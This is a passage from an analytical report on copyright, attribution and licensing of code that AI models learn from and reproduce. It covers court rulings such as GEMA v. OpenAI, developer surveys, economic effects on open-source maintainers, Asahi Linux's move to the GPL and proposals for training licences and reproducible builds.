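Meeus and colleagues measured functional memorisation by counting functions whose behaviour matched but whose text did not. The filter mainly removes behaviour, so most of the functions they counted would probably give the original authors no legal claim to credit. Courts can compare more in a longer program, such as how its author divided the work among dozens of parts. That is one reason why Blanchard's comparison of chardet's old and new designs is more relevant to a court than a token-matching score.

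The filter step would also remove much of what Moumoula and colleagues examined as possible traces of copying. Where the task dictates a program's imports, settings and constants, a court would disregard them as the product of outside factors.

Not every US court uses the Altai steps in this form. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity*, a comment on its model jury instructions, describes a two-part test. The "extrinsic" part is an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, and the "intrinsic" part concerns whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the two works similar in their "total concept and feel". Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) notes that many other circuits require courts to filter out unprotected elements first, and reports that judges in a case about a tattoo criticised their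 own court's approach. The intrinsic part is a poor fit for software, because few ordinary readers could judge the total concept and feel of a shipping function.

### Access and independent creation

Someone who writes the same thing without copying does not infringe, however close the match. A plaintiff must therefore show copying as well as similarity, usually by showing that the defendant had access to the work. According to Justia's summary, the Ninth Circuit recently upheld the dismissal of a suit over a fictional character because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged either access or similarities too striking for independent creation.

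Language models make this rule harder to apply. A programmer who has never visited A. Author's repository could honestly say that she wrote her shipping function independently, with Copilot's help. But if Copilot's model trained on the repository, the code could have reached her through the model. Copying doesn't have to be conscious to infringe. In 1976, a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord" and held him liable. It would be odd if a programmer could avoid that result by using a tool trained on the original.

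An author also can't win merely by showing that a model trained on all of GitHub. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit abandoned its rule that strong proof of access lowers the similarity a plaintiff must show. Comparing a target model with a reference model would be much better evidence, since it tests whether the similarity depends on training. So would a RepoMark result together with a close match, although a company could still argue that the match came from a fork.

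### General methods and patents

Copyright in the United States does not protect general methods, because section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. The Supreme Court had already applied this rule in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), when it held that copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system could stop others from copying the book but not from using the system.

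The European Union's software directive similarly does not protect the ideas and principles that underlie any element of a program, including its interfaces. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the directive in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). SAS sells statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming studied a licensed copy of that software, without access to the source code, and built a rival that could run the same scripts. The Court held that a program's functionality, programming language and file formats are not forms of expression that the directive protects.

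"Functionality" covers much of what this report calls program logic, so `parcel_fee` looks as safe in Europe as in America. But the Court added that a company might have copied part of the original program if it had obtained the source code behind the language or the file format and used it to create similar elements in its own program. World Programming had not seen SAS's source code, but a model trained on public repositories has been exposed to their source code. A European author could argue from that difference, but would still have to show that the model used the expression in the code and not only the ideas.

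SAS also lost in the United States, where the Federal Circuit in 2023 upheld the dismissal of its copyright claim because SAS had not shown which parts of its input formats and output designs remained protected once the unprotected elements were filtered out. Authors who bring claims about program logic will probably have to show which parts of it are protected too.

Patents are the exception to the freedom to use methods. An inventor with a patent can stop others from using a method for about 20 years from the application, even if they came up with it independently. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a US patent on RSA, a widely used encryption method, until 2000, so American programmers who wrote their own RSA code needed a licence. If a model suggested a method still under patent, its user would need a licence too, and would probably get no warning. The inventor can win payment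 or a court order to stop the use, but not credit in the code. Few open-source authors apply for patents on their techniques, and abstract ideas carried out on a computer have been much harder to patent since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

A German ruling goes further than any in *Doe v. GitHub* on whether a model itself contains copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court was convinced that ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

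PwC's *LG München* explains that the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs, found them too long and complex to match by chance, and concluded that the lyrics were present in the weights. EU law gives authors control over reproduction in any form, so it did not matter that the model stored the lyrics only as probability values. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that the EU exception for text and data mining applied. That exception lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them.

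*GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), by Open Future, a think tank that studies open access to knowledge, argues that the judgment confirms that the exception covers training if the model memorises nothing. Other lawyers think the court misunderstood the technology. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, for example, argues that the judges wrongly classed memorisation as reproduction.

It is reasonable to infer from a long match that the model's weights contain the passage. But Liu and colleagues showed that models can complete passages after seeing only near-duplicates, so a match doesn't identify which copy the model learned from. This matters more for code, where copies may carry different names and licences, than for a lyric whose songwriter owns the rights to every copy.

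The Munich court's reasoning would apply fairly easily to software, because the software directive also gives authors control over copies of a program in any form, in whole or in part. If a model could reproduce `shipping_cost` in response to a simple request, its weights would contain a copy. The MIT licence would permit that copy if the notice came with it. German law could therefore require developers to include a notice with a model's weights, which no developer now does. This would apply only to code that the model has memorised and that is original enough to protect.

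The same court has since ruled against Suno, a company whose AI system generates music. Conventus Law reports that the court accepted a single output per song as sufficient proof. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs, but the court held that repeating the same neutral prompt does not steer a model towards a particular result. This reasoning would help an author who tests a model with an ordinary request, but it would help less if the author prompted the model with the first 100 tokens of their own file, as most extraction studies do.

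Neither decision is final. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich and was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). An English judge reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). She held that an image generator's weights were the product of statistical patterns learned in training, not an infringing copy. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* cautions against treating the German and English rulings as opposites, because the evidence differed. In the English case, the parties agreed that the model did not store the training images.

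The Court of Justice could settle the matter for the EU, but perhaps not soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), which does not bind the Court, recommends that it decline to answer the questions about training, since nothing indicates that Google trained its models on these articles. Szpunar discusses the questions anyway and takes the provisional view that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction.

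### Who owns code that a model wrote

A new licence can bind strangers only if someone owns the copyright in the code, and in the United States code that a model wrote may have no copyright owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone do not generally make the user the author. People can own the parts they write themselves, and their creative selection or editing of the model's output. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are therefore documenting their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets. British law, by contrast, treats the person who arranged for a computer to generate a work as its author, though the government consulted in 2024 on abolishing this rule.

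If nobody owns a piece of code, anyone can copy it without permission, so an MIT notice or a copyleft condition on it has no legal force. Fontana doubted chardet's MIT licence for this reason. The problem is worse for copyleft projects, since anyone could use the unowned parts in a closed product. But if the model had reproduced A. Author's text, A. Author would still own that text, and the notice would still be required. A project that mixes human and AI-written code may therefore have some files with an owner, some with none and a few owned by an unnamed third party, even though its licence file names one person for all of them.

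## What developers expect and what lost credit costs

US law requires little of a company that trains a model on open-source code. Many authors expect more, such as a say in whether companies train on their code, credit, or a share of the income. These expectations alone are not enforceable in court, but they matter because open source depends on people who can stop publishing at any time.

### Surveys of developers

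In *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) surveyed 574 developers in 73 countries over six weeks from 21 January 2024, and later interviewed seven of them. They asked whether training on source code should require attribution or payment, and what respondents thought of a model that trained on their code without permission or produced code similar to theirs.

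The developers disagreed widely about who should own AI-generated code and who should be paid for it, but they tended to see using it as much like using any other existing code. That comparison doesn't settle the question of credit, because programmers who reuse existing code are supposed to keep its copyright notice.

The survey's sample leans towards people who like AI coding tools. The researchers emailed 30,659 people who had starred, copied, watched or contributed to any of 30 GitHub repositories related to AI code generation. Fewer than 2% of them, 574 people, sent back a complete and valid response. Of those, 97% were familiar with generating code this way, and nine in ten of that group used it in their work. Only 247 of the respondents worked on open source. Programmers who avoid AI tools, or who left GitHub because of Copilot, were unlikely to be invited. The survey also took place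 before agents could rewrite a whole library in a few days.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 32 people for *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, deliberately including six who had asked for their code to be removed from The Stack, a dataset for training code models. These six stressed opt-in consent, meaning that model developers must ask before using someone's code. People who opted out had complained that the opt-out system might be illegal and was morally wrong, since it puts the work on the author. Respondents as a whole cared most about control over their data, intellectual property and the environment. Most would accept no more than a 10% loss of accuracy for an ethically sourced model. Three-quarters agreed that the survey had improved their understanding, so some of these opinions were probably newly formed.

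*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 31% of practitioners in AI and language technology favoured using copyrighted material for training without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the public. The researchers note that practitioners may have a conflict of interest because many have highly paid jobs in the field. The question was about copyrighted material in general, so the answers are weak evidence of the views of programmers who publish code under a licence that already permits most uses.

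Other surveys concern disclosure within projects. In early results from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software for running services in data centres, over half of respondents wanted contributors always to disclose AI assistance, for instance with an "AI-authored" tag, and another 20% wanted this in specific cases (CNCF, 2026). Reviewers want the tag so that they can check the code more carefully. It names the tool but not the people whose code the tool learned from. In the small developer survey in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025), respondents worried about unlicensed training data, and one remarked that the licence of generated code is unclear. Another objected to outside regulation and wanted people to use AI's full potential.

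None of these surveys sampled from the authors whose code is in a training set. Researchers could use The Stack v2's records to survey a random sample of those authors.

### What a model might owe

Programmers learn from one another's code, and hardly anyone credits everything they have read. People who think models should be held to no higher standard have a good argument from the principles of free software. The Free Software Definition includes the freedom to study a program, and the common licences place no conditions on someone who only reads the code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) summarises a further argument from the open-source advocate Stefano Maffulli, that the GPL gave everyone the right to change a program but most people lacked the skill to do it. Someone who can't program can now use that right by telling an agent to repair an abandoned library. On this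 view, AI models serve the purpose for which many authors published their code.

Other developers reply that credit is what authors receive for open-source work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that credit can bring income: a reputation that leads to jobs, consulting clients who find the author through the documentation, and sales of paid add-ons. A. Author asks only that copies of `shipping_cost` keep one copyright line. Someone who learns from the repository knows where it is and may recommend it, report a bug or hire its author, but a model can pass the same knowledge to millions of people who never see the author's name.

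There is some evidence that names matter to contributors. In GitHub's Open Source Survey (2024), support for anonymous contributions was 51%, down from 60% in 2017, while the share of people contributing under a pseudonym rose from 12% to 20%. A pseudonym hides a contributor's identity but still lets them build a reputation. However, support for anonymity could also have fallen because of worries about security.

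A third group wants credit to go to contributors collectively. Model developers could list the repositories they trained on, acknowledge them in a model's documentation, or pay into a fund. Open-source projects already do something similar. Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy*, for example, keeps individual names out of source files because lists of names go out of date. Where a copyright statement is necessary, it credits "The Asahi Linux Contributors", and the project's Git history records who wrote what. But a contributor to Asahi Linux belongs to a group that people have heard of and can show an employer the Git history, while a list of training repositories gives contributors neither a known group to belong to nor a record of their work.

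### Comparing a model with a human reader

Models operate on a larger scale than individual programmers do, but that doesn't change what the licence requires. In 2021, GitHub counted one matching suggestion for every ten user weeks, or about five a year for a full-time user. A programmer might well copy that often without a model. But a million such users would receive about five million matching suggestions a year, all from one company that could reduce the number by changing its product. The size of the training data also weakens each author's claim, because any one file is a tiny part of it.

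A company can keep and search everything its model was trained on, and HybridSourceTracker and Copilot's own matching feature show that this works for copied text. This matters more than the difference often cited, that a person can remember where an idea came from and a model can't. People forget too, and nobody expects them to credit a habit they picked up ten years ago. But a programmer who forgets a source has an excuse that the company doesn't have, at least when an answer repeats several distinctive lines. For a general method, which a search can rarely trace to one person, the company is in much the same position as the programmer.

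The argument about profit is weaker than it sounds, because programmers also earn money from what they learned by reading free code, and both the MIT licence and the GPL allow people to sell software. Many open-source authors also benefit from the models. In the Open Source Survey, 72% used AI tools for code or documentation. But a model's users may not give authors the attention they used to get in return for their code, such as visits, questions and bug reports, because an agent can do all the reading and its user may not know which packages it chose.

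### Fewer visitors and more downloads

Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, is the clearest example of an author losing income. Its weekly downloads have kept rising, but its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that traffic to its documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%. The company sells products to people who find them through the documentation. The lost visits may not explain the whole fall in revenue, because AI models may also be able to write some of what those customers used to buy.

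People can stop seeing a project's name without anyone breaking its licence. When an agent installs Tailwind, the package includes its MIT notice, but no one reads it. Better enforcement of attribution would therefore do little for Tailwind. It could do more for Adafruit, because a model's answer can reproduce the company's example scripts without its name.

Better causal evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. An earlier study that Koren and colleagues cite compared it with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than it would otherwise have been. That meant less visible, credited help, though some of the missing questions were probably repetitive.

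Maintainers also have new work unrelated to credit. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI output. Volunteers spent hours checking flaws that didn't exist.

Total contributions, by contrast, have not fallen. Uploads to public repositories on GitHub kept rising in 2025, and another study found that programmers who adopted AI tools contributed 3.6% more code per quarter. More uploads could mean more code that nobody else uses, so these figures don't show whether open source is healthy.

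### A model of how open source could shrink

Koren and colleagues use an economic model to work out where these trends could lead. "Vibe coding" is building software by telling an AI agent what to make, often without reading the code. Their model has four parts:

1. A developer pays to build a program before knowing how good it will be.
2. The developer then publishes it only if the reward will cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. The reward is a fixed amount per user.
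3. Each user picks the package that suits them best and uses it either directly or through an AI agent.
4. Developers build new programs out of existing packages, so a larger and better supply makes the next program cheaper.

Agents have two opposite effects. They make packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new ones. But the researchers also assume that only direct users bring any reward. If a share *v* of all use goes through agents, then

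reward per user = old reward × (1 − *v*)

In the model, the number of published packages is proportional to the reward per user, so both fall by the share *v*. The table shows the results of the formulas with the researchers' preferred values.

| Change compared with no AI agents | 30% of use through agents | 50% | 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that developers build | −33% | −54% | −74% |
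| Packages they publish | −30% | −50% | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | −1% | −3% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | −13% | −23% | −36% |

Users benefit less, even though the model includes the convenience of agents as a gain. Almost all of the loss comes from having fewer packages to choose from.

These results are consequences of the model's assumptions, not forecasts. The 70% fall in published packages follows directly from the assumption that agent users bring no reward. If instead developers use agents but everyone else still deals with projects directly, the same formulas give 16% more programs, slightly better quality and no change in the number of published packages. The model also fixes the number of users, so it leaves out people who start using open-source packages because an agent makes it easy. Tailwind's rising downloads suggest there could be many of them. One important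 value, how readily users switch between packages, comes from a study of video games because nobody has estimated it for open source.

The model also assumes that people publish for a return from users. Many contributors have other reasons. Organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' working time, and a company that needs a library will probably maintain it whether or not strangers read the documentation. In an extension, Koren and colleagues allow for income that doesn't depend on how people use the software. If agent users bring in nothing and account for 70% of use, at least 84% of the reward would have to come from such income. They think many projects are well short of that.

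Koren and colleagues prefer a remedy similar to Spotify's payments to musicians. AI companies would share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents load their packages, which the companies could already count. Koren and colleagues calculate that to keep as many developers as before when 70% of use goes through agents, each agent user would have to bring in at least 84% as much revenue as a direct user. This is much more demanding than their statement that agent users need only bring in some revenue, even if less than direct users do.

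The scheme would also pay nothing to most of the authors whose code trained the models, because it covers only packages that an agent installs. A. Author would get nothing when a model writes `parcel_fee` from memory. Payments by use would go mostly to the few most used packages. Only about 10 million of GitHub's 125 million repositories have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. The scheme would give maintainers a reason to inflate their install counts and AI companies a reason to steer agents away from packages they had to pay for. Still, for a project like Tailwind, money from agent use would help more than a better notice.

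### Asahi Linux leaves the MIT licence

Asahi Linux, the project that makes Linux run on Apple's recent Macs, chose the MIT licence for most of its own code so that other free operating systems, such as the BSD family, could reuse it. In November 2026 it announced that it was moving all its repositories to the GPL, version 2 or later.

According to the statement, which Slashdot quotes at length, people had tried several times to "hijack our work" to replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple hardware. It says that in extreme cases they had taken unfinished code from contributors' personal copies and published it without attribution, or had it "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin". The statement also blames AI companies' demand for training data and hostility towards free software. The quoted passages don't identify anyone or include any of the copied code,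 so outsiders can't check how much of it a model had rewritten.

The project said that the MIT licence "explicitly allows this". That is only partly right, as the table shows.

| What the project complained of | Under the MIT licence | Under the GPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying code without credit | A breach, if the copy is substantial and omits the notice | A breach |
| Rewriting code with a model | Allowed without credit if only ideas remain | Allowed without credit if only ideas remain |
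| Selling a product based on the code | Allowed, even if the source is closed | Allowed, but buyers must be able to get the source under the GPL |

The GPL adds the most in the last row. A company can no longer build a closed Linux system for Macs on new Asahi code, although it can still sell an open one. The GPL might also make uncredited copies easier to find, because a distributor who complies must offer the source. But someone who hides where code came from may not comply with either licence, and a thorough AI rewrite can get past the usual similarity detectors.

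The project gives credit through its Git history, at least under its policy from before the change. That history isn't included when someone copies a single file, so even an unaltered copy names nobody. A line in each file linking to the project would be an easy improvement under either licence.

Asahi's objection to rewriting is consistent with its own rules, though. Contributors may read Apple's published source code to learn how the hardware works, but they may not "reimplement identical code flows or algorithms". Copyright doesn't protect algorithms, so this rule is probably stricter than the law requires.

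People who already received code under the MIT licence can keep using it on those terms. The change may matter more for new code, because graphics support for Apple's M3 chips is still unfinished and work on the M4 and M5 has barely begun. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reports that the switch is still under way and compares it with Wine's. Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems, switched from the MIT licence to the LGPL in 2002 because of closed versions of its code, long before language models.

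The change hurts people who did nothing wrong. OpenBSD's support for these Macs relies on Asahi's bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and BSD developers have criticised the change. One possible benefit is that companies that train only on permissively licensed code would have to leave out Asahi's new work, though their filters could miss mislabelled copies.

### Licences that cover training

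Some developers want a licence that extends copyleft to AI. Anyone who trained a model on the code would have to release the model under the same terms, as the GPL requires for a modified program. This would directly address the complaint that companies take from open source without giving anything back.

If training is fair use, however, a company can ignore the condition unless it has agreed to the terms as a contract. If the condition did apply, a few lines of code could determine the licence of a model trained on billions of files, so most companies would leave the code out. That would satisfy programmers who object to the training, but not those who want credit for it. The GPL also forbids people to add restrictions, so programmers probably couldn't combine code that carries the condition with GPL programs.

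A licence that forbids AI training outright would be simpler, but it would not count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which doesn't allow licences to exclude fields of use. Without planted marks like RepoMark's, its author would also find it difficult to tell whether a company had broken it.

### Reproducible builds in place of copyleft

Like Armin Ronacher, Hatta argues that the ease of rewriting code has undermined copyleft. Hatta also points out that the GPL relies on the assumption that source code determines the program people run. That doesn't hold for a language model, whose weights also depend on the training data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, and even the type of chip.

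In June 2026, Hatta proposed reproducible builds as a remedy. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Debian and other Linux projects already use this method to check that nobody has tampered with a program between its source and its release. For an AI model, the same declared data, code and settings would have to produce identical weights.

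Authors would benefit mainly from the declared data, because they could check whether it included their repository, which they usually can't do now. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires only enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. A. Author couldn't use a description of similar data to check whether the model was trained on `shipping_cost`. With the declared data, researchers could also remove one repository, train again under otherwise identical conditions, and get a much better reference model than the ones Meeus and colleagues had to use.

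The proposal faces large practical obstacles. Researchers have reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, but repeating the training of a large language model is too expensive for almost everyone, and many developers can't legally redistribute their training data. Unlike copyleft, the proposal also has no legal force, because no law requires a company to make its training reproducible.

Reproducible builds also don't solve the rewriting problem that Hatta describes. They can prove that a program came from a particular set of source files, but not that the people or agents who wrote those files worked independently. The chardet rewrite could pass such a test without affecting Pilgrim's objection.
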